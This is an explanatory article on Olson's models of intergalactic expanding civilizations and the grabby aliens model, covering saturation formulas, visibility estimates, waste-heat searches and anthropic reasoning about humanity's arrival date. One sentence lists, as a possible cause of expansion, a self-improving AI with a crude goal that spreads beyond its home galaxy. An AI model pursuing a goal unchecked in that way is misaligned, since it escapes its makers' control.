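# Olson's aggressively expanding civilizations and the grabby aliens model

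## How expanding civilizations fill the universe

An aggressively expanding civilization, or expander for short, is a hypothetical civilization that spreads between galaxies in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light and uses the matter it reaches. S. Jay Olson, a physicist at Boise State University, has modelled such civilizations since 2014. The two main inputs to his models are how often expanders appear and how fast they travel. From these he calculates how much of the universe expanders already hold and what an astronomer on Earth could see of them. The same mathematics also makes it possible to use the date when humanity appeared as evidence of how common expanders are. In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors published a similar model of what they call "grabby" aliens.

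People have searched for extraterrestrial intelligence for over sixty years without identifying a technosignature, an observable trace of technology, according to *Upper limits on transmitter rate of extragalactic civilizations* (2023). Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 based an argument on this absence. Probes that copy themselves could cross the Milky Way many times over within the galaxy's lifetime, so if anyone in this galaxy had ever launched one, copies of it should be here. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reviews the replies, including Carl Sagan and William Newman's suggestion that the probes' makers might have bypassed the solar system on purpose and Geoffrey Landis's that colonization might leave large voids. Tipler also thought that most of the universe should be full by now, but he never did a calculation that included the expansion of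 space. Kipping credits Olson with the first such calculation.

Olson argues that a civilization that has filled its own galaxy will probably go on to others. He relies on a 2013 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who found that travel between galaxies is hardly more difficult than travel between stars and mostly just takes longer. A civilization that has filled a galaxy of a hundred billion stars has also shown that it has the spacecraft, does not mind expanding, and values distant resources. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, calls the inference that it will probably continue the "expansion hypothesis" and admits that it is far from self-evident. A one-in-ten chance of continuing is enough for his conclusions in that paper, but a one-in-a-thousand chance is not.

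### Distances in a stretching universe

Space expands, so a region of fixed size in ordinary light years does not keep the same galaxies in it. Cosmologists therefore use comoving coordinates, a grid that stretches along with space, on which distant galaxies stay roughly where they are. Multiplying a grid distance by the scale factor a(t) gives the physical distance at cosmic time t, counted from the Big Bang. Today a = 1; when galaxies were half as far apart, a was 0.5. Comoving volume is volume on the grid. Distances are in billions of light years (Gly), times in billions of years (Gyr), and speeds in fractions of the speed of light.

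A craft moving at speed v relative to the galaxies around it covers a grid distance of v dt/a(t) in a short time dt. The same craft would have covered a greater grid distance in that time when the universe was young and a was small. This distance will keep shrinking as cosmic expansion accelerates, and even light that leaves today will never get beyond about 16.6 Gly on the grid.

The past light cone is the set of all places and times from which light could have reached us by now. At each past moment it is a sphere centred on us, and the earlier the moment, the larger the sphere on the grid.

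### What Olson assumes

Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, describes his approach as conservative about physics and aggressive about technology. He starts from five assumptions:

1. The universe follows the standard cosmology until life begins to change it.
2. Technology allows self-replicating spacecraft, sustained travel at a good fraction of light speed over cosmological distances, and efficient conversion of ordinary matter into radiation.
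3. Civilizations that push outward almost as fast as their craft can fly end up with most of the resources, ahead of those that spread slowly under population pressure.
4. Expanders appear at random places, at a rate that the modeller specifies.
5. An expander spreads in every direction until it meets another, takes all the matter it can use, and consumes mass for energy at some specified rate.

If probes can replicate themselves, a civilization needs to build only one to colonize thousands of superclusters. Self-replication also makes restraint hard to sustain. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) points out that a civilization stays home only if everyone agrees to, because one isolated decision to launch is enough to start the expansion. Civilizations have a motive to expand because more resources help with nearly any goal, and a reason to hurry because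 the accelerating expansion of the universe carries matter permanently out of reach.

Olson's model does not require most civilizations to expand. Those that stay home occupy a negligible volume, so he leaves them out of the calculation. He notes the irony that the more inward-looking advanced life usually is, the better his model applies, because rare expanders have room to grow to cosmological size. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) uses q for the fraction of human-stage civilizations (technological, but still on their home planet) that later expand.

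Olson also supposes that expanders reach a technological ceiling set by physics before they set out, so no latecomer can retake occupied space with better machines. This ceiling suggests that everyone travels at about the same speed. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, observes that engineers are already working on probes meant to fly at 0.2c, while reaching c is impossible. Going faster must become much harder somewhere between those speeds, and every mature civilization will find the same practical limit. The argument makes a shared speed plausible but barely narrows down its value, and the model depends on the cube of that speed.

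In Olson's account, civilizations reach the limits of technology through an intelligence explosion, a burst of ever faster technical progress. One possible cause of expansion he lists is an accident in which a self-improving AI with a crude goal has no reason to stop at its home galaxy.

The model depends on some of these assumptions more than others. If self-replicating craft could not cross between galaxies, the whole account of expansion would have to be reworked. If no civilization could turn much matter into radiation, one parameter would go to zero and the rest of the model would be unchanged. If latecomers could conquer occupied space, that would change how the universe is divided among expanders but not the total they hold. If expanders were common, their domains (the regions they have taken over) would collide before growing larger than about 0.25 Gly, the scale above which matter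 is spread roughly evenly, and smooth spheres would describe the domains poorly.

A civilization may not keep expanding once its frontier is out of contact with home. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates which colonies can get a signal home before cosmic acceleration cuts them off. For an expansion that starts now and meets nobody, these colonies make up a fraction 1/(1 + v)³ of the final volume, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That is half at about 0.26c, about 30% at 0.5c, and an eighth as the speed approaches c. A civilization that expanded purely for the good of its home planet would have no reason to settle the rest. Endless expansion makes more sense if each colony has its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, and such an expansion would also continue if values drifted over billions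 of years.

### From one sphere to the whole universe

Suppose an expander sets out at time t'. By time t its domain is a sphere on the comoving grid, with volume v³V(t',t), where

V(t',t) = (4π/3) × (∫ dt''/a(t''))³, with the integral running from t' to t.

V is the volume that a flash of light emitted at t' would have filled, and the factor v³ reduces it to account for the frontier's slower speed. A real frontier would advance in hops. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, imagines spacecraft that coast for millions of years between galaxies and stop for a thousand or ten thousand years to reproduce. These stops barely slow the frontier, and each launch restores the craft's speed, so the frontier keeps a steady pace. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, tested the smooth sphere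 against a map of over 40,000 galaxies and found it a good approximation.

Physicists already had the mathematics to describe many such spheres growing at once. In a first-order phase transition, such as the boiling of water, bubbles of the new phase form at random places and grow until none of the old phase remains. Around 1980, Alan Guth, Henry Tye and Erick Weinberg calculated how much of the old phase would be left at any time if the early universe had gone through a similar transition. Olson replaced the bubbles with expanders. A region of space is saturated once an expander has reached its galaxies and put them fully to use, and g(t) is the fraction of the universe still unsaturated at time t.

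The derivation is short. Pick any point and ask whether it is still free at time t. An expander that started at t' has reached the point only if it started close enough, which means inside a sphere of volume v³V(t',t) around the point. Write f(t') for the appearance rate, the number of expanders that appear per cubic Gly of comoving volume per Gyr. In a short interval dt', the expected number of starts inside that sphere is f(t')v³V(t',t)dt', so the chance of no such start is one minus that number. Starts are independent of one another, so the chances for all the intervals multiply, and a product of very many factors just below one is an exponential:

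g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t') v³V(t',t) dt'), with the integral running from 0 to t.

Kipping reaches the same expression from the textbook rule for random arrivals. If the expected number of arrivals at a point is X, the chance of none is e^(−X). When X is 1, 37% of space is still free.

The formula correctly counts the space filled, even though it includes phantom expanders that "appear" in already saturated space and lets spheres pass through each other. A phantom born inside a domain travels no faster than the domain's own frontier, so it never overtakes it. When two real domains meet and stop, together they cover exactly the space that two overlapping spheres would cover. In a rival formula by László Csernai and Joseph Kapusta, merged bubbles go on growing as the sum of their separate volumes. Olson rejects it for this purpose because the design of the probes, not a jump in energy at the bubble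 wall, drives his frontiers outward.

This all assumes that every civilization expands at the same speed. If speeds differ, a fast phantom (a hypothetical civilization that starts in space already occupied) could expand beyond a slower civilization's domain, and the exponential formula would overstate how much space the fast expanders take. Olson's general model replaces the formula with coupled equations that he solves numerically.

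### How often expanders appear

Nobody knows how high the appearance rate is, but how it changes over cosmic time is easier to guess. Olson estimates this change by simplifying a model of planet formation by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver. The star formation rate climbs steeply until 3 Gyr after the Big Bang, then declines to a tenth of its peak by today. Rocky planets need elements heavier than helium, which stars make, so he takes the abundance of these elements at any time to be proportional to all the star formation up to then. Multiplying this abundance by the star formation rate gives a formation rate for Earth-like planets. He assumes that intelligent life takes at least 4.5 Gyr to evolve and that a planet stops being habitable at 6 Gyr. The appearance rate at any time is then proportional to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 Gyr old. It is zero for the first 4.5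 Gyr of cosmic history and tiny until about 7.5 Gyr.

The lag comes from a single case, the Earth, and the window leaves out planets around small red stars, which stay habitable far longer. For the present day the second point hardly matters. The papers from 2018 on write f(t) = αF(t), where F(t) carries the time dependence, with a peak value of 1, and α is the rate at that peak. Everything about the past then collapses into one number:

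g(t₀) = exp(−αv³s), where t₀ is today and s = ∫ F(t)V(t,t₀) dt ≈ 1268 Gly³ Gyr.

Here s is the total spacetime volume inside our past light cone, with more weight given to periods when civilizations could readily appear. Olson tried two simplified versions of F(t), one that declines as sun-like stars die out and one that stays constant indefinitely to account for red dwarfs. They give similar values of s, 1223 and 1226, because they differ only in the far future.

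Take α = 0.001. At the peak, a thousand cubic Gly then produce one expander per billion years. That is a sphere more than 6 Gly in radius, with something like 300 million galaxies in it at the galaxy density Kipping uses. The product αs is 1.268. At v = 0.5, v³ is 0.125, the exponent is 0.159, and g is 0.85, so about 15% of the universe is saturated now. At v = 0.9 the exponent is 0.924 and the saturated share is about 60%. Other combinations follow in the same way:

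| Expansion speed | α = 0.0001 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2c | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5c | 1.6% | 15% | 80% |
| 0.9c | 9% | 60% | 99.99% |

*Share of the universe saturated today, from the short formula.*

Increasing α by a factor of 100 to 1,000 takes the universe from nearly empty to nearly full, but α is uncertain by far more orders of magnitude than that. Olson's later work tries to constrain α using the date of humanity's arrival.

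The meaning of α differs between the papers. In the 2015 models, α multiplies an integral over the 1.5 Gyr window, and that integral does not peak at 1. In *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe* (Olson 2018, first circulated in 2017), α is the probability that technological life arises on a planet with suitable conditions. A value of α from the 2015 to 2017 papers therefore cannot be used directly in the short formula.

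Kipping estimates that half the universe is full today if about one galaxy in a million has ever produced a civilization expanding at 0.1c, or one in a billion if expansion is near the speed of light. These figures assume that expanders have appeared at a constant rate since 4.5 Gyr after the Big Bang. If they start appearing at 7.3 Gyr instead, the 0.1c case requires one galaxy in 240,000. With Olson's F(t), which rises later still, the requirement is roughly one in 100,000. All of these fractions are tiny, but later starts require more expanders because the earliest ones do much of the filling.

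### Early starters, fast movers and waste heat

Olson's 2015 paper works through a default scenario, chosen for its convenient timescales and not because he thinks it likely. Expanders travel at 0.5c and appear at α = 0.01 on the 2015 scale. Each galaxy becomes saturated 0.1 Gyr after the first probes pass. In this scenario the universe is 88% saturated today. (The short formula gives 80% for the same two numbers, which is the difference in scale at work.)

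In the default scenario, a civilization that starts expanding today fills 0.31 cubic Gly on average. That is about 300 times the volume of the Virgo Supercluster, but without competitors the same craft would eventually fill about 2,400 cubic Gly. One of the earliest civilizations would fill, on average, several hundred times as much as one that starts today, because it has more time and more empty space around it, and because its craft cover more of the grid per year while the scale factor a(t) is small.

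A civilization that starts expanding later can end up with less space when both it and its rival have faster ships. Olson's 2016 paper considers two civilizations with the same top speed, where the second sets out just as light from the first one's launch reaches it. If they start 3 Gly apart, his volume formula gives the second its largest final domain at a shared speed of about 0.74c. At higher speeds, the first civilization's head start outweighs what the second gains from faster ships.

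Speed and frequency trade off through the product αv³. If expanders are ten times slower, they must be a thousand times more common to saturate the same share of the universe, although what an observer could see changes. Olson compares the default expanders with a second kind that expands at 0.01c but appears 100,000 times as often, and finds that the slow kind's αv³ is still only 0.8 times that of the fast kind. This is his main reason for thinking that fast expanders will hold most of the universe even if they are very rare. The time taken to saturate each galaxy also matters, but less. When he compares craft at 0.5c that saturate a galaxy in 0.01 Gyr with craft at 0.52c that take 0.1 Gyr, the slower craft lead early on but the faster ones overtake them.

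The 2015 paper also asks whether all this activity would alter the universe itself. Expanders that consume mass for energy turn matter into waste heat, which is radiation. The conversion leaves the energy density ρ unchanged at first but adds pressure p, and in general relativity pressure gravitates as well:

ä/a = −(4πG/3)(ρ + 3p) + Λ/3

The left side is the acceleration of cosmic expansion, G is Newton's constant, and Λ is the cosmological constant, which drives the acceleration. More pressure means slightly slower expansion. If expanders can use 1% of all matter and burn half of it every 10 Gyr, the scale factor and the expansion rate shift by about one part in 100,000 at most. With 5% of matter and a half-life of 1 Gyr, the shift approaches one part in 1,000. The change in the expansion rate fades as the cosmological constant becomes dominant, but the scale factor remains slightly smaller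 permanently.

Olson calls his estimates of how much matter life could consume, and how fast, "effectively pure guesses". He assumes that dark matter stays out of reach. Stars hold less than a tenth of ordinary matter, so the higher estimates would require harvesting thin gas on an enormous scale. By 2018 he had dropped the effect of this consumption from his predictions for searches because he judged it too small to matter.

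## What could be seen from Earth

The frontier of a fast expander travels close behind the light that reveals it. Ignoring the expansion of space, the first light from an expander that sets out 1 Gly away takes 1 Gyr to reach Earth. At 0.5c the frontier arrives after 2 Gyr, so observers here could see it coming for a billion years. At 0.9c it arrives after 1.11 Gyr, which leaves about 110 million years of warning.

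### The expected number

Olson turns this into a count. Pick a past moment t'. Light that left at t' from anywhere inside a sphere of volume V(t',t₀) around us has had time to reach us. An expander that started in the inner part of that sphere, of volume v³V(t',t₀), would have had time to reach us too, and our galaxy would now be saturated. It is not, so no expander started there. Over all past moments, these inner spheres make up the past saturation cone. A visible expander must have started inside the past light cone but outside the past saturation cone, in a volume of (1 − v³)V(t',t₀). Multiplying by the appearance rate and adding up over time gives the expected number of visible expanders:

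E = α(1 − v³)s

Here s is 1268 Gly³ Gyr, the same value that sets the saturated share. Because expanders appear independently, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−E).

For α = 0.001 and an expansion speed of 0.5c, the expected number of visible domains, E, is about 1.1, and the chance of seeing at least one is 67%. At 0.9c, E drops to 0.34 and the chance to 29%, even though expanders would already have filled about 60% of the universe, compared with 15% at 0.5c. E is proportional to α, so a tenfold lower α reduces the chance at 0.5c from 67% to about 10%.

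E slightly overcounts because it includes phantom expanders born inside existing domains. Phantoms don't affect the chance of seeing at least one expander, because whenever a phantom is visible, so is the real expander whose domain it lies in.

The formulas for E and for the saturated share, which we can call h, both contain αs. Eliminating it leaves a relation that needs no estimate of how often expanders appear:

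p = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1)

where p is the chance that at least one domain is visible. When half the universe is saturated, p is 99% at 0.5c, 48% at 0.8c, 23% at 0.9c and 2% at 0.99c. At 0.9c, an even chance of a sighting requires a universe that is already about 85% full. The relation holds for any human-stage civilization at any cosmic date, whatever the history of planet formation. Olson concludes that we should expect to see no domains by default, and that anyone who searches is hoping for exceptional luck.

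### Shape and size on the sky

An expander at a given distance is visible only if it started within a certain window of time. If it had started earlier, its frontier would have passed us by now, and if it had started later, its light would not have reached us yet. Expanders that started early in the window look largest, and those that started near its end look tiny.

A domain grows as a sphere but appears stretched toward the observer. Light from the far side has farther to travel, so it must have left earlier, when the domain was smaller. Light from the near side left later, when the frontier had advanced further. Olson derives the apparent outline from this difference in travel time. On the comoving grid, the near edge appears (1 + v)/(1 − v) times as far from the domain's centre as the far edge does. That is three times as far at an expansion speed of 0.5c and 19 times at 0.9c.

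The same geometry limits how large a domain can look. Just before the frontier arrives, the domain covers a fraction (1 − v)/2 of the sky. A domain that expands very slowly could therefore fill almost half the sky, but one expanding at 0.9c never covers more than 5%.

Typical sizes are smaller, because expanders were rarer in the past and most of those in view started late in their windows. Olson calculates the median size of the nearest visible domain for a range of speeds and appearance rates. Wherever the model predicts a visible domain, the median is within a factor of ten of 1% of the sky, which is the area of about 2,000 full Moons. With the appearance rate that makes humanity's actual date of arrival most probable, the median falls from 2.7% of the sky at 0.1c to 0.22% at 0.5c.

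All the domains together cover a fraction 1 − exp(−αv²(1 − v)²s/4) of the sky. For a fixed α this is greatest at 0.5c, since slower domains stay small and faster ones are visible only briefly. With α = 0.001 it comes to 2% at 0.5c and 0.3% at 0.9c. Olson's own table instead fixes α by supposing that humanity arrived at an average date among comparable civilizations, or unusually late. Either supposition allows far fewer expanders if they are fast, so the coverage falls steadily with speed:

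| Expansion speed | Humanity at the average date | Humanity two standard deviations late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 11% | 98% |
| 0.3c | 2.3% | 53% |
| 0.5c | 0.7% | 21% |
| 0.7c | 0.2% | 6% |
| 0.9c | 0.02% | 0.5% |

*Share of the sky covered by at least one domain.*

Domains would look large on the sky but be far away, typically a billion light years or more. Hardly any would be visible beyond 8 billion light years, because light from there left before expanders had appeared in any number. Examining every galaxy in detail out to such distances would be very expensive, so Olson suggests many narrow, deep surveys scattered over the sky. A survey that looks far enough in the right direction will pick up a few altered galaxies in a domain, and astronomers can map the rest afterwards. If domains cover 1% of the sky, a hundred narrow fields placed at random have a 63% chance of hitting one, and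 three hundred have a 95% chance.

### Frontiers that outrun light

A galaxy takes some time T to change its appearance after the probes arrive, so the visible frontier trails the probes. The discussion so far has ignored this delay, which hardly matters for most purposes. Even a delay of 100 million years, which Olson considers extremely long for colonizing a galaxy, changes the speed of the visible frontier by less than 1%.

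Very fast probes combined with a very long delay produce something stranger. The visible frontier at time t passes through the places that the probes reached at time t − T, and space has stretched in the meantime. The distance the probes covered in a year has stretched too, and the visible frontier now crosses that longer distance in a year. Its speed is

v × a(t)/a(t − T)

which exceeds the speed of light if space has stretched by more than a factor of 1/v during the delay. Relativity survives because nothing travels along with the visible frontier. Probes that arrived earlier, moving slower than light, make the changes on the spot, much as a row of preset timers can switch on lamps in a sequence that runs faster than any signal between them. An observer in the path of such a frontier gets no warning, and the first visible sign of the expansion is a change in the observer's own galaxy.

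The conditions are extreme. Stretching was faster when the universe was younger, but even 7.5 Gyr after the Big Bang, a delay of half a billion years requires probes at about 0.95c. Olson considers a case with probes at 0.94c and a delay of 0.8 Gyr. In that case, the visible frontiers move faster than light until about 11.5 Gyr after the Big Bang, so no one can see a domain from outside before then. Today 98.8% of that universe is saturated, but saturated galaxies are visible from only 2.5% of the remaining space.

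### Searches for engineered galaxies

A civilization that captures the light of an entire galaxy is type III on the scale Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. The usual picture is a galaxy whose stars are surrounded by swarms of solar collectors, known as Dyson spheres. The collectors must shed the energy they absorb as heat, so the galaxy would look unusually dim in visible light and bright in the infrared.

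In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues looked for this signature among about 100,000 galaxies in the catalogue of WISE, an infrared space telescope. They found some odd galaxies but no sign of engineering. Natural dust and the surroundings of giant black holes also glow in the infrared. This limited the search to civilizations using more than roughly 50 to 80% of a galaxy's starlight, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026).

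Two searches from 2026 are more sensitive. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set an upper limit on the waste heat of each of 19,617 galaxies. They conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies can be turning an amount of starlight equal to a fifth or more of the Milky Way's into heat at around room temperature. Their method counts all of a galaxy's infrared light as possibly artificial, so it gives safe upper limits but, as Curtis and colleagues object, could never identify a candidate.

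Curtis and colleagues modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each galaxy together, using its brightness in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. They tested the method by adding simulated waste heat to the data. In galaxies that have stopped forming stars, they could detect swarms that captured 4 or 5% of the starlight. In dusty spirals, the swarms had to capture about 20% to be detected. None of the 129 galaxies showed a swarm, but because the sample is small, up to 2.6% of galaxies could still host swarms that capture a quarter of the light. The team plans to extend the method to about ten million galaxies.

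These searches are a weak test of Olson's domains because they cover only nearby space. Half of Huang's galaxies lie within about 0.28 Gly, a sphere that holds roughly one part in 20,000 of the volume out to 8 Gly. Olson calculates how far a full-sky survey must reach to find one expander on average. If humanity arrived at an average date, the distance is 1 Gly for expanders at 0.1c. At 0.5c no distance is enough, because the expected number in the whole visible universe is only 0.24. If humanity is two standard deviations late, the distance drops to 0.09 Gly at 0.1c and 0.8 Gly at 0.5c. Olson therefore judges that the WISE result probably rules out slow expanders if humanity is very late, but the result barely constrains the other cases.

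The searches also examine galaxies one at a time, as if each type III civilization stopped at the edge of its own galaxy. In nearly all of Olson's scenarios, a survey is more likely to detect a civilization that began outside the survey's range and expanded into it than one that stayed in a single galaxy. This assumes that single-galaxy civilizations are no more common than expanding ones. A group of neighbouring galaxies that all look unusual should also be easier to recognize at several Gly than a single unusual galaxy.

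*Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki 2016) describes an older search that reaches much farther, though for a narrower target. A heat engine is most efficient when it discards its heat at the lowest possible temperature, so Lacki reasons that an advanced civilization might wrap its galaxy in a screen of artificial dust barely warmer than the cosmic microwave background, the 2.7-kelvin radiation left over from the Big Bang. Such a galaxy would be a bright microwave source. None of the sources that the Planck satellite catalogued at 100 GHz has the right spectrum, which rules out wrapped galaxies like the Milky Way out to 2.3 Gly and wrapped clusters of galaxies to about 11 Gly.

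The cluster limit extends past every domain Olson expects to be visible, so it strongly tests for expanders that wrap whole clusters. It is a weaker test for expanders that wrap individual galaxies. If they travel at 0.5c and humanity is one standard deviation late, the expected number within 2.3 billion light-years is one, and there would still be a 37% chance of finding none. For civilizations that build anything else, Lacki's conclusion that type III societies basically do not exist in the observable universe goes further than this evidence supports.

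*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* finds from radio observations that at most one moderately large galaxy in a million emits artificial radio waves at the type III level. This limit does not apply to expanders that have no use for such powerful transmitters.

Nobody knows what a saturated galaxy would look like. Olson mentions engines that feed matter to microscopic black holes and run on the radiation the black holes emit. A galaxy full of these engines might keep its normal starlight and give off more waste heat. His geometry does not depend on such guesses, so it applies to whatever alteration astronomers look for.

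### Quiet expansion

All these estimates assume that a saturated galaxy looks different from a natural one. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that successful expansion would be hard to notice. Once a civilization has robotic industry that can maintain and extend itself away from its home planet, sending out probes takes almost none of its resources. A 10-kilogram probe at 0.01c carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in Earth's orbit gathers in hours. The probes would carry archives, instruments and perhaps genomes as insurance against disaster at home, a purpose that does not require enclosing stars. A cautious civilization would also limit how often its probes copy themselves, to avoid losing control of them, and would leave living planets alone. On this view, the failure to find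 waste heat excludes only civilizations that use energy on a galactic scale.

Ivliev is writing about the Milky Way, and his probes, unlike Olson's expanders, use only a small part of what they find. A galaxy with a few dormant archives in it is not saturated, and new civilizations could still arise there, so quiet expansion of this type would barely affect the saturated share. The objection would be stronger if a civilization took everything and hid it, but that is harder to do, because the energy it uses must leave as heat. Lacki's search shows that even very cold heat leaves a trace at microwave wavelengths. Ivliev also has no evidence for quiet probes. He takes the absence of any known artefact in the solar system to mean that probably no old civilization within reach of us ever got that far.

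Olson grants that expanders might avoid detection or use resources in ways we can't see, and says the model could easily include such cases. If only a fraction of expanders are detectable, the expected number we could see falls in proportion, as Olson and Ord point out for surveys that miss some civilizations for any reason. With a tenth detectable, the earlier E of 1.1 becomes 0.11. Olson's main reply is that relativity already hides most fast expanders, even if they don't try to hide. Since the model predicts an empty sky for fast expanders anyway, an empty sky is not a reason to believe that expansion is quiet, although this doesn't show that it is loud.

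### What a sighting would mean

If astronomers found a domain, it would limit how far humanity could ever expand. Olson works out the limits assuming that both civilizations travel at the same speed, that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and that nobody shares or fights.

The boundary forms where the two frontiers arrive at the same moment. When the later civilization sets out, the earlier one has already expanded to some radius, so every point on the boundary is farther from the earlier civilization's home than from the later one's by that radius. Points whose distances from two centres differ by a constant amount form a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the later civilization.

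Suppose humanity starts expanding, at the same speed as a rival, just as the first light from the rival's expansion arrives. By then the rival's frontier has covered a fraction v of the distance between the two homes, so at 0.9c it is already nine tenths of the way here. If the rival's home is 3 Gly away, humanity can expand only 0.15 Gly in that direction before the two frontiers meet. At 0.3c, humanity could expand 1.05 Gly.

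The latecomer's domain grows with the shared speed up to the optimum of about 0.74c given earlier, then shrinks:

| Shared speed | Latecomer's final volume (cubic Gly) | Share of what it would fill alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3c | 290 | 55% |
| 0.75c | 1,350 | 16% |
| 0.9c | 910 | 6% |
| 0.99c | 120 | 0.6% |

*Final domain of a civilization that launches on first seeing a rival 3 Gly away.*

A distant rival leaves us surprisingly little more volume than a nearby one. Over a wide range of expansion speeds, the volumes left by a rival just outside our supercluster and by one 8 Gly away differ by less than a factor of two. A more distant rival has also had more time to grow before its light reaches us.

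Two visible domains can trap the observer. Olson calls a civilization trapped if it runs into a rival's boundary in every direction before cosmic acceleration would have stopped it. If both rivals are 3 Gly away and 90 degrees apart on the sky, this happens at any shared expansion speed above 0.758c. The threshold falls to about 0.29c if they are on opposite sides of the sky.

These are the best cases for the latecomer, because they assume that the rivals have only just started when their light arrives and that no others are approaching unseen. Astronomers are least likely to see a rival before it arrives if it expands at the speeds that would confine humanity most tightly.

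## What humanity's date of arrival says about their number

The saturated share and the number of visible expanders both depend on α, the overall scale of the appearance rate, which nobody can work out from biology. Olson and Ord consider every order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰ per cubic Gly per Gyr equally plausible a priori for the related rate at which human-stage civilizations arise, and say even this range may be too narrow. The main evidence that could narrow it is that humanity arose 13.8 Gyr after the Big Bang, in a galaxy that no expander has saturated.

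Philosophers disagree about how to use such evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist in some comparison class. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), we favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they imply.

Suppose a coin toss decides how many civilizations a small universe will ever contain. Heads gives one, and tails gives ten that appear one after another. You know only that you belong to one of them. Under SSA, the chance of heads stays at 50%, because either result produces observers. Under SIA, the chance of tails rises to 10/11, because tails produces ten times as many observers. Now you learn that your civilization was the first. This was certain under heads and had a one-in-ten chance under tails, so the chance of heads rises to 10/11 under SSA and returns to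 50% under SIA. The same date of arrival can therefore lead to different conclusions under the two rules.

### Treating humanity as a random arrival

Olson's earlier papers use SSA. The comparison class is every human-stage civilization that ever arises in an unsaturated galaxy. Olson assumes that these civilizations follow the same history F(t) as expanders but are more common by some unknown constant factor. Arrivals at time t are then proportional to F(t) multiplied by g(t), the fraction of space still free, and the probability distribution of arrival times is

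p(t) = g(t)F(t) / ∫ g(t')F(t') dt', with the integral running over all of cosmic history, past and future.

The unknown constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, but α remains because it determines how quickly g falls and cuts off later arrivals.

This inference requires humanity's date of arrival. Kipping points out that under SSA we can learn almost nothing about how full the universe is from the fact that we live in free space. Even an infinite universe that is 99.999% full has gaps, and all its human-stage civilizations live in them.

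Olson first calculates the distribution of arrival times without expanders. In a model that allows for gamma-ray bursts, the mean arrival time is 15.6 Gyr and the standard deviation is 5.5 Gyr, so humanity is about a third of a standard deviation early. Expanders remove the later arrivals, which lowers the mean. At one value of α the mean equals today's date, and at higher values humanity is later than average. Each assumption about how late we are therefore corresponds to one value of α, which Olson finds by numerical search.

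He does this for 81 scenarios, which combine nine expansion speeds from 0.1c to 0.9c, three degrees of lateness and three histories of habitability. The baseline history follows planet formation alone. The second adds gamma-ray bursts, brief and extremely bright explosions that can destroy a planet's ozone layer and that were more frequent in the past. Tsvi Piran and Raul Jimenez, in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe* (2014), conclude that bursts made life like Earth's impossible until about 5 billion years ago. Olson's milder version excludes a planet only if a burst has caused an extinction there in the previous 200 million years, and by his formula a little over half of otherwise suitable planets would have passed that test 5 billion years ago. The third history, a stress test, has far more early extinctions than the evidence supports.

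| Expansion speed | Humanity at the mean | One standard deviation late | Two standard deviations late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 57 | 520 | 1,800 |
| 0.3c | 2.1 | 19 | 67 |
| 0.5c | 0.40 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 0.7c | 0.11 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.9c | 0.021 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

*Expected number of visible expanders in Olson's gamma-ray-burst model.*

The product αv³ and today's saturated share are both constant within each column. Calculated from the table, that share is about 6% in the first column, 40% in the second and 84% in the third.

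The columns are hypotheses that Olson varies, and he has not found that humanity is late. A universe with no expanders, in which we are slightly early, fits our date of arrival about as well as the first column does. The date can therefore count against high values of α, which would make us improbably late, but it cannot exclude low ones.

### Is there a typical time?

Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, reject this kind of argument and name Olson's as an example. We can ask whether our place in space is typical because the universe is uniform enough on large scales to have a spatial average, but it is not uniform in time. Averaged over an endless future, the rate of star formation is zero, which alone makes our star-forming era exceptional. Nobody knows enough about the far future, including what civilizations will do to it, to say which era is normal.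 They compare assuming that our era is typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the current score is typical enough.

Part of this objection does not apply to Olson's calculation. He averages over civilizations rather than over time, and g(t)F(t) falls to zero as expanders fill space, so his mean is well defined. But Ćirković and Balbi accept typicality only if we know how habitability changes over time, and Olson knows least about F(t) at future times. If planets around red dwarfs suit intelligent life as well as Earth does, F could stay flat for another ten trillion years. Without expanders, humanity would then be among roughly the first 0.05% of arrivals instead of slightly early. The grabby aliens model starts from that extreme earliness.

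SSA also requires a choice of comparison class, which SSA itself does not determine. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies SSA to a wide range of possible universes, without fixing humanity's lateness in advance. When the class contains only human-stage civilizations, the result is about 85% confidence that there are no expanders in the region humanity could ever affect. This conclusion reverses if it is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. When the class also includes the inhabitants of expanders' domains, the calculation favours the lowest possible expansion speed, because fast expanders would create vast numbers of observers unlike us.

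### Why a dangerous past predicts more neighbours

Under Olson's method, a more dangerous early universe surprisingly increases the number of expanders we should expect to see. At 0.5c, with humanity's arrival date at the mean, the expected number rises from 0.24 in the baseline history to 0.40 with gamma-ray bursts and 0.75 with extreme extinctions. Olson (2017), in *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds*, reports the same pattern at every speed and every degree of lateness.

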